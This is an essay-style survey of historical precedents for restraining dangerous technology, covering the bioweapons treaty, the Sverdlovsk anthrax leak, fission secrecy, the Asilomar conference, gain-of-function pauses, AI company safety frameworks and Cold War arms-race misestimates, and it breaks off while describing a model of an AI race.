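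### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. Soviet authorities seized the doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. The explanation was believable because people do sometimes catch anthrax from infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, and the CIA asked Meselson to help assess the evidence. When Soviet doctors presented the official account in the United States in 1988, Meselson called it plausible.

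Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In May 1992, as president of Russia, he said that the military had caused it. Meselson went to the city the next month with a team that included his wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the security police, and the samples showed that victims had breathed in the germ. Guillemin interviewed families to find out where each victim had been in early April.

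The team mapped these places and found that most lay in a narrow strip running south from the military compound. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. Bad meat could not easily explain this pattern. The team published its results in 1994 and documented 66 deaths. Statecraft gives a range of 66 to 300, and the true number may be higher than 66 because the hospital records were lost.

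It took 15 years to establish what happened, and for part of that time a leading supporter of the treaty found the cover story credible. He had no right to visit the city, so he could judge only the evidence Soviet officials chose to show him.

### Did Soviet planners think the Americans were cheating?

Many on the Soviet side probably did believe that the American weapons programme had continued. Nixon had allowed defensive research to go on, including work on offensive methods where it was needed to prepare a defence. From outside, such work can look much like a weapons programme. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Wampler adds that a retired head of the American programme had boasted in 1964 that germs could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. He thinks the discovery of the CIA's secret store was probably another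 important motive for the Soviet programme. The discovery may have helped to justify the programme later, but it cannot have started it, since Biopreparat was already at work two years before the Senate hearings.

Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States had a hidden programme like their own. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991 and finding them abandoned or converted to other work. The American government may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a continuing American biological programme. If he was right, the reports were meant to make the Soviet Union waste money, but they also helped persuade its leaders that the treaty was a sham.

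Meselson is more cautious about Soviet motives. He told PBS that the Soviet government may have thought Nixon's decision was a trick, or may have believed it and wanted the weapons anyway as a hedge against weaknesses elsewhere in its forces. He is also drawn to the idea that a small part of the government kept the programme going without serious review from above. The American programme had run in much the same way for 15 years.

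### The failure of the verification protocol

The revelations of the early 1990s persuaded many members that the convention needed checks on compliance. Experts began studying the options in 1991, and negotiators then worked on a protocol, an additional agreement that would require members to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. The George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001.

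American officials said that the protocol would not catch cheats. Ambassador Donald Mahley said it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts" at undeclared sites. Officials also said that visits could expose commercial secrets and interfere with defensive research. Stronger inspections would have caught more cheats but also exposed more secrets. The two objections could still both be true of the same plan, which is the difficulty Volpe describes.

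Meselson thinks the commercial objection was exaggerated. The drug industry's association opposed visits, but when he asked Roy Vagelos of the drug company Merck, Vagelos said he would welcome them. He explained that Merck had few secrets in its factories, because the price of a drug has little to do with the cost of making it, but that it had more in its research laboratories. This was one executive's opinion, given after the talks had collapsed.

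Members still exchange annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many send incomplete reports or none. Wasil and colleagues counted three full-time staff in the convention's support unit. In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, possibly with measures on compliance and verification. In December 2024 the group came close to agreeing on new bodies to review scientific advances and organise cooperation, but it needed consensus and did not reach it. Members had hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. Its final deadline is the next review conference, due no later than 2027.

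Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, noted that the United States wanted to use AI to monitor compliance, and warned that cheats might adapt the same tools to avoid detection. Software could help sort through trade records and scientific papers, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a closed laboratory.

### Has the ban restrained anyone?

The most thorough public study, cited by Bertherat and colleagues, found that 44 countries had been suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. It concluded that 18 probably never had a programme, three only considered one, and 23 had or probably had one. Most of the 23 had given up their programmes by the time they joined the convention.

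These figures could mean that the convention persuaded countries to stop, or that countries stopped for their own reasons and gave up nothing by signing it. Meselson believes that many more countries would have had vigorous programmes if the United States had continued, but nobody can check that. South Africa had been a member for years when it ran a secret programme in the 1980s, and Iraq had signed but not yet ratified when it built weapons in the same decade.

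Still, governments that want biological weapons now hide their programmes and deny having them, whereas the American programme of the 1960s was a fairly open part of national defence. Secrecy makes a programme harder to staff, test and use as a threat, and it gives insiders like Pasechnik something to expose. Giordano thinks the norm, the shared belief that such weapons are unacceptable, "still matters immensely", although he doubts it is enough to govern modern biotechnology.

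### What writers conclude for AI

Wasil and colleagues compared the convention with four other agreements on dual-use technologies and concluded that any international agreement on AI will need robust verification. Their main evidence of what happens without it is the Soviet case. But Iran, another of their cases, was already subject to inspections when an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed its hidden nuclear work in 2002. In both cases the crucial information came from people. Inspectors made the greater difference afterwards, because they could go to Iran, while Meselson could not visit Sverdlovsk until 1992. An AI agreement would therefore need protection for whistleblowers as well as technical checks on chips and data centres.

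A ban without checks can leave the side that complies exposed. The United States destroyed its stocks while the Soviet Union caught up and, by most accounts, overtook it. The United States could withstand this mistake because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A government that stopped developing advanced AI because a rival promised to do the same might have no comparable protection, especially if AI improved most of the rival's other forces.

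Critics of the comparison also argue that governments gave up biological weapons because they had little military use, and that this is not true of AI. Lewis, writing for CEPA, calls such weapons "easy to create, but hard to use", since they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He adds that AI is not itself a weapon, that nobody yet understands it well enough to set lasting limits on its performance, and that calls for an international agreement are premature. Lewis overstates some of this. Meselson says that no country has developed a biological weapon without a massive effort. Lewis also says that nobody has used one beyond two small attacks, but Japan used them in China during the Second World War.

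His main point is harder to answer. AI already helps armed forces analyse intelligence and plan operations, and it earns money for the companies that make it. Nixon could close the weapons programme without giving up vaccines or antibiotics. A president who wanted to do the same with AI would first have to decide which part to give up, and the most capable models serve both civilian and military users.

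Meselson's argument about cheap weapons applies to AI better than the argument about military usefulness does. Training an advanced model is expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing, so if a leading country develops a dangerous ability, poorer rivals may soon have it too. In 1969 the risk that weapons would spread this way was a reason to stop, because the United States did not need them itself. With AI, a government may instead keep the ability and guard the weights more closely.

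A narrower comparison may hold for AI systems that nobody can control. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue, in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, that germs engineered to cause pandemics have no value even as a deterrent, because they would spread back to the country that released them. An AI system that its makers could not control would be a similarly poor weapon, and rivals could have a common interest in not building one. But while governments can predict that a highly contagious germ will cross borders, they may disagree about whether a particular AI system can be controlled, and the government most confident that it can be controlled has the least reason to stop building it.

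## When have scientists held back from dangerous research?

Scientists who came to fear their own research have managed to hold it back several times since 1939, usually by withholding a narrow class of results or pausing a narrow class of experiments for a year or less. Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme by giving an order, but scientists have to persuade their colleagues, many of them competitors, and often need help from journals and funders. AI companies have instead promised in advance to add safeguards or stop if their models become dangerous enough.

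| Case | Who agreed | What stopped | How long | Who broke ranks | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Physicists in the United States and Britain | Publication | Under a month | Joliot-Curie's team had never agreed | Open publication |
| Fission, 1940 | American physicists and editors | Publication | Until official secrecy took over | Two Berkeley physicists, unaware of the danger | Wartime secrecy |
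| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists worldwide | Some experiments | Seven months | Nobody | Safety rules tied to grants |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | 39 influenza researchers | Work on spread between mammals | A year | No reported breach | Government funding reviews |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | US government | Federal funding for some work on three kinds of virus | Three years | Does not apply | Case-by-case review |
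| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | 38 scientists at first | Attempts to create them | No end date | No reported breach | Talks on where to draw the line |
| Largest AI models, 2023 | No leading company | Nothing | Does not apply | Does not apply | Company safety frameworks |

### The attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep their findings about chain reactions secret, but he never asked them to stop the research. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he proposed in 1935 that laboratories in Britain, the United States and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. His patents also made them suspect that he was after money.

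The discovery of fission made the matter urgent. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi that they should keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi called the possibility remote and put it at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard and Fermi both thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down a startling possibility and Szilard by preparing for it. Ord reports the same misunderstanding in discussions of AI safety, where AI researchers think it cautious to assume that progress will not speed up and safety specialists think it cautious to assume that it will.

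By the middle of March, Szilard and Fermi had both shown that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then met Edward Teller in Washington to decide whether to publish. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and Teller were against it. Fermi said that this was a democracy and accepted the majority's decision.

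Before they left Washington, they learned that Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski in Paris had published the same finding. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons released by each fission. They let George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia University, decide whether to publish, while Szilard's friends tried to persuade everyone else to withhold their results.

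Under their plan, scientists would still send papers to journals to get credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two leading British physicists and a rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy could work but went along with the plan.

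The French refused in early April. Szilard had written to them in February to say that he might cable if American physicists agreed on secrecy, but weeks had passed without one. Fermi had written two days after Szilard and had not mentioned secrecy. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, his team did not expect a bomb for many years, and they needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting.

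Mistakes contributed to both decisions against secrecy. The French cabled that the proposal came too late because the Carnegie group's results had already reached the American press, but those results concerned a different and harmless effect. Pegram decided to publish partly because the secret seemed to be out. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the Columbia work, but Szilard had told that physicist about it in confidence.

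On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard, attributes the start of nuclear weapons programmes in several countries to Joliot-Curie's publication. Weart claims only that it prompted official research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. His claim is easier to defend, since fission was public knowledge and several physicists had already thought of a chain reaction.

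### The unilateralist's curse

Szilard faced a problem that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can take an action, such as publishing a result, without the others' agreement. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm. Some will be too optimistic, and the most optimistic person decides for everybody. The group therefore acts more often than it should, even if all its members are careful and mean well.

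Suppose that publishing would do harm, and that each laboratory has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

where n is the number of laboratories. For five laboratories this comes to 41%, and for twenty it comes to 88%. If the five voted and all accepted the result, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%. Real laboratories read the same papers and tend to make the same errors, so a vote would help less than this.

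Bostrom and his colleagues recommend pooling the estimates and following the middle one, which amounts to a vote. Ord thinks Fermi escaped the curse this way when he accepted the majority's decision in Washington. But a vote can solve the problem only if it includes everyone who is able to act. Only three people voted in Washington, none of them from Paris, and Fermi went back to his own view as soon as he heard the French news.

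### What physicists did keep secret

American physicists had more success in 1940. In February Szilard wrote a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it yet. Weart presents this as restraint, but Szilard says he planned to publish unless the government asked him not to and took some action on the research. He was using the threat of publication to speed up work on a chain reaction.

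That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, but agreed when Pegram asked. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. Turner, who had not realised that this was an easier route to a bomb, also agreed to delay publication.

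In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, without seeing its connection to weapons. Other scientists protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to read papers on fission before publication. Journal editors cooperated voluntarily, and Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed on fission, without any government involvement.

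Later in 1940, German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which was always in short supply. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and the Germans apparently did not notice it. German scientists also came up with the idea of a plutonium bomb independently that July. Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the journals. Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

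### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Unlike Szilard, who withheld results while pressing for a bomb, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat quit the bomb project. He had joined the British team at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In his 1985 article *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled hearing General Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he left at the end of the year. Security officers suspected him of being a Soviet spy, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

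Historians usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. By his account, some colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, while others feared for their careers or thought they should wait until after the war to object. He published his memory of the dinner forty years later. He also had a personal reason to return to Europe, because his wife was missing in occupied Poland.

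Rotblat's departure did not slow the work. Ord cites an estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on the project, so one physicist could not stop the bomb by refusing to help, even though one laboratory could give away a secret. Rotblat had more influence afterwards through the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

### The gene-splicing moratorium

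In the 1970s biologists went further than Szilard and stopped some experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) traces the decision to 1972, when Paul Berg's team at Stanford joined DNA from a tumour virus to other DNA and planned to put the result into gut bacteria. A colleague objected, and Berg dropped the plan. The next year new methods made such work much easier. Scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and it set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments.

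Grace finds that everyone observed the moratorium, although some eminent scientists thought it unnecessary. It lasted until February 1975, when scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules. The rules required stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and a few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made the rules a condition of its grants. Companies also followed them voluntarily. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, voted against the final statement.

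Restraint was easier than it had been in 1939 for several reasons. The leaders of the field proposed the halt, gave up experiments of their own and promised colleagues that they would review the halt by a set date. Funders cooperated, and many biologists expected Congress to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. The organisers also put new scientific results on the programme because they thought a meeting on risks alone would bore people.

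The dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody knows whether the rules would have worked against a real one. Grace imagines dangerous organisms escaping about once a month, and better precautions halving that rate. This would be a great improvement if each escape caused stomach aches, but if the first escape could destroy civilisation, it would only delay the disaster by about a month. One of the main precautions, using weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory, also proved less reliable than its designers believed.

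### What Asilomar left out

The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the meeting's agenda. One working group still warned of military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them. The omission looks worse now than it did then, because the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was already expanding its secret biological weapons programme. But a few days' discussion among biologists would hardly have stopped it. At a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, scientists discussed pathogen research and biological weapons, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

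Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the participants had considered only the experiments they wanted to do, and had ignored commercial uses and misuse outside universities. The public also had little say. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the local council imposed its own ban on the research and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

Berg believed that biologists won public trust by drawing attention to the dangers of their own work. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks this approach may have protected scientists' independence in the short run but eventually bred distrust. Both can be right, because Berg was describing the first years after the Asilomar conference and Hurlbut the half-century that followed. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that participants at the conference spent little time on dangers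 more than five years away because they had enough to do with experiments that were already possible.

### Bird flu and the American funding pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. In December an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods. Oye (2012), in *Public Sector Governance of Emerging Risks*, discusses the dispute alongside an Australian experiment, published in 2001, that unexpectedly made a mouse virus deadlier. In both cases the argument over publication began after the scientists had done the work.

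In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year because governments needed longer to write rules. The advisory board changed its mind during the pause, and both papers on the earlier experiments had appeared in full by June.

The US government imposed the next halt itself. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread among mammals. It could only ask scientists with other sources of money to pause such work. The pause at first affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted about half of them. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) summarises a workshop on the risk assessment that NIH planned to commission. In December 2017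 the government lifted the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Reviewers saw only a few proposals in the first years because the funding agencies chose which ones to refer to them.

The effect of such a pause depends on which research it covers. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus research that it was funding in Wuhan through an American non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance. Critics attacked that decision after Covid-19 appeared, and a technical question about grants became a partisan one. The origin of the pandemic remains unsettled. Megan Palmer of Stanford makes a less partisan criticism in Lab Manager's *U.S. Needs a New Approach for Governance of Risky Research*. She says the United States lacks the procedures and public information to weigh the risks of such research against its benefits, and so keeps reacting to events.

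In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy that covered more germs and gave universities a larger role in reviewing proposals. On 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump ordered the office to replace it within 120 days. He also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries where he considered research poorly supervised, and paused it in the United States until the new policy was ready. Institutions that break the rules risk losing federal research grants for up to five years. In July 2025 *Nature* reported that NIH was suspending dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis. The science office missed its September deadline, so the pause continued without detailed rules. Trump could enforce his restrictions much more strongly than Berg could, but Berg's committee had told biologists fairly exactly which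 experiments to avoid.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for attempts. They thought making one would take at least ten years, which made it the kind of distant danger that the scientists at Asilomar had neglected.

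Some of the signatories had a personal stake in the research. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The field as a whole gave up little, however, since nobody was close to success and no company depended on the result. Decisions about the intermediate steps are harder. Chemists want to go on making single mirror-image molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs, and they disagree about whether to build a mirror-image version of the cell's machinery for making proteins. This machinery would help produce such drugs, but it would also bring a mirror bacterium closer.

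### Promises by AI companies

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted a pause that covered every important developer and that outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose one if companies would not agree to it. No leading company paused, and no government required one to. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. Unlike Berg and his colleagues, who gave up their own experiments, most of the people who signed the 2023 letter did not train large models and so had no such work of their own to pause.

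AI companies instead began to make conditional promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first of the main safety frameworks. It required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain capability thresholds, such as being able to give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set such thresholds. Developers can accept this kind of promise more easily than a moratorium because they do not have to agree that the danger has already arrived.

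The thresholds did affect what companies released. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stronger filters because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons. But adding safeguards to a product costs much less than stopping work on it. Anthropic had not had to pause training under the policy before rewriting it on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

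The old promise always had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly developing AI. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. The 2026 revision made these exceptions the general rule.

Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that the strongest security measures might be impossible without state help. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish safety plans, which it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports.

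Chris Painter of the research organisation METR told *Time* that he understood the change but worried that danger could now build up gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called its article *The end of voluntary pauses*, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work later in 2026 after security incidents. A more basic criticism is that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause for safety is most valuable when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and the revision removes the promise in many of those cases.

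Anthropic's argument resembles Fermi's after the news from Paris, when he saw no point in keeping secret what a rival had published. Szilard thought the Americans should still withhold their results, because the French would eventually want to see them and would have to join the agreement to do so. Anthropic has less to bargain with, since AI companies already keep much of their research from one another. Its new policy allows for a pause when the company is well ahead and the danger is serious, but its own leaders decide whether both conditions apply.

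## Were the rivals really racing?

Fear of a rival started or enlarged several of the largest weapons programmes of the 1940s and 1950s. American officials greatly overestimated Germany's atomic project and the Soviet Union's bomber and missile forces, but the first Soviet atomic bomb came about four years earlier than they expected. AI companies and governments now cite their rivals as the reason they cannot slow down, and they too have to guess at much of what those rivals are doing.

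### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because two chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and, as Ord notes, the German war office had begun a secret nuclear project that spring. In June 1942 Arthur Compton told Vannevar Bush that the Germans might be dropping fission bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence on the German project. He assumed that German physicists knew whatever his own colleagues knew, and his warning also helped his case for speeding up the American work.

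German officials chose differently that same month. Albert Speer and the physicists advising him thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, according to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022). The paper draws mainly on books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg.

*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) uses the costs, staff and timetable of the Manhattan Project to work out what Germany would have needed. Popp and his colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach, but that Germany might just have made a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started a determined programme by about the middle of 1940. Germany spent roughly 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. An army report of February 1942 praised the new element 94 (plutonium)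 in its introduction and conclusion, but recorded no work on it. The technical chapters also left out the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which is how a bomb works. No German physicist had made a calculation like that of Frisch and Peierls, so officials had no sound basis for a decision.

Historians still dispute why Germany did not build a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Allied search for the German project, thought Heisenberg and his colleagues had not understood the physics and later pretended that they had only wanted a reactor, as Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* recounts. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, says the German physicists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply and say the physicists never tried to build a bomb. According to DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer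 to the nuclear bomb?*, the government scrapped a weapons programme in July 1942, but Popp and colleagues think no such programme existed. All agree that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required, and it never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

### When the Allies found out

British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was not a serious threat. Some of the best evidence was in German scientific journals. Popp and colleagues count about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays published there during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls read the journals for the British and found them "reassuring". In March 1944 Oppenheimer sent a security officer a German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception.

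General Groves would not rely on such evidence. He later said that until the Americans had positive knowledge to the contrary, they had to assume that Germany's best scientists had the full support of its government and industry. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as saying that any other assumption "would have been unsound and dangerous". Goudsmit reached his conclusion in November 1944, after examining captured documents and laboratories, but Groves did not accept it until the following spring. His rule made sense in 1942, but by 1944 it meant that almost no evidence could count against the threat, because spies could report a factory they had found but could not prove that none existed.

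Einstein came to regret the letter. According to 19FortyFive, he told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. He was gentler on himself in 1952, when he wrote that he "did not see any other way out", as quoted by National Geographic (2017). Madan reports that in 1954 he called signing the letter his "one great mistake", but added that the German danger had given "some justification". He probably blamed himself too much, since the letter led to Briggs's slow-moving committee and the British findings of 1941 did far more to start the crash programme.

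Belfield argues that the scientists who pressed for the bomb brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, but this is a guess about a world without the Manhattan Project and is hard to test. The decision to start is easy to defend given what people knew at the time. The German threat is a weaker justification for the pace of work in late 1944, although by then the war with Japan had given officials another reason to continue.

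### The Soviet bomb

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In July 1948 the CIA's director told President Truman that a Soviet bomb was possible by the middle of 1950 but most likely in the middle of 1953. The agency repeated those dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. An American weather plane had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

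Belfield says that the United States expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Groves did expect it to take at least that long, but the CIA's most likely date was about eight years after Hiroshima, and its earliest date was wrong by less than a year.

Groves had counted partly on a shortage of uranium to delay a Soviet bomb. The United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but Ord points out that low-grade ore is too common for such control to last. Soviet troops also found uranium in Germany, which let the Soviet Union start its first plutonium reactor about a year earlier. American analysts knew little of this, and did not yet know how much Soviet spies had learned at Los Alamos. The surprise of the first Soviet bomb test helped push Truman towards the hydrogen bomb.

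### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers than the United States. They then feared that it would have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach another continent in about half an hour.

| Soviet programme | American estimate | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb | Most likely mid-1953 (CIA, 1948 and 1949) | 29 August 1949 |
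| Long-range bombers | Hundreds (estimates of 1954–57) | 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, and 93 ever built |
| ICBMs | Several hundred by 1960–61 (air force and CIA, 1958) | Four in 1961, by Ellsberg's account |

The bomber figures come from Belfield and leave out the Tu-95, another Soviet long-range bomber. Even with the Tu-95s included, the Soviet force stayed well below the forecasts. In response to those forecasts, the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers, most of them medium-range.

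Ellsberg worked on nuclear war plans at RAND and believed in the missile gap. If the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles, it could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. He worked 70-hour weeks, and he and another young colleague stayed out of RAND's generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. He later wrote that the new count of Soviet missiles "virtually demolished" the belief that the Soviet Union was set on world conquest like Hitler's, since it could have built many more missiles in those years and had chosen not to.

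His figure of four is lower than the 10 to 25 Soviet launchers in the official, CIA-led estimate of September 1961. Either number was far too small for a disarming attack, and the United States had about 40 ICBMs.

Until spy planes and satellites brought back photographs, analysts had no way to count the weapons Soviet factories had made, so they counted what the factories could make. Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his country turned out missiles "like sausages". American contractors had a financial reason to encourage it too. In a *Financial Times* column that the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic in October 2026, the historian Adam Tooze cites a Brookings study that put American spending on the nuclear arms race from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1990s dollars. Much of it went to private contractors, who, he writes, did their best to keep Washington alarmed.

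### How a false race becomes a real one

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis explained that it is worst when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and attacking first brings a large advantage. Early ICBMs met both conditions. A missile meant for retaliation looked the same as one meant for a surprise attack. The missiles also stood unprotected and took hours to fuel, so a government that feared an attack had a reason to fire first.

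The United States kept building missiles after it learned the true count. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a new type kept in protected silos. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States was well ahead, which showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. The next year Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs in large numbers and overtook the United States around 1970. American fear of a Soviet force that did not exist in 1958 thus helped to produce one, although Soviet leaders had other motives, including their humiliation over Cuba. Four days before Gilpatric spoke, Khrushchev had announced the largest nuclear test in history, which took place on 30 October 1961, so Belfield goes too far in describing the test as a response to the speech.

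The German case was not a security dilemma in this sense, because German leaders were not responding to the Manhattan Project. American leaders were racing a country that had dropped out. Meanwhile the Soviet Union, their wartime ally, had been responding to the project since 1942 and was following it through spies, though American leaders expected it to lag far behind.

### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, where

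score = *c* − *s*

Precautions therefore slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

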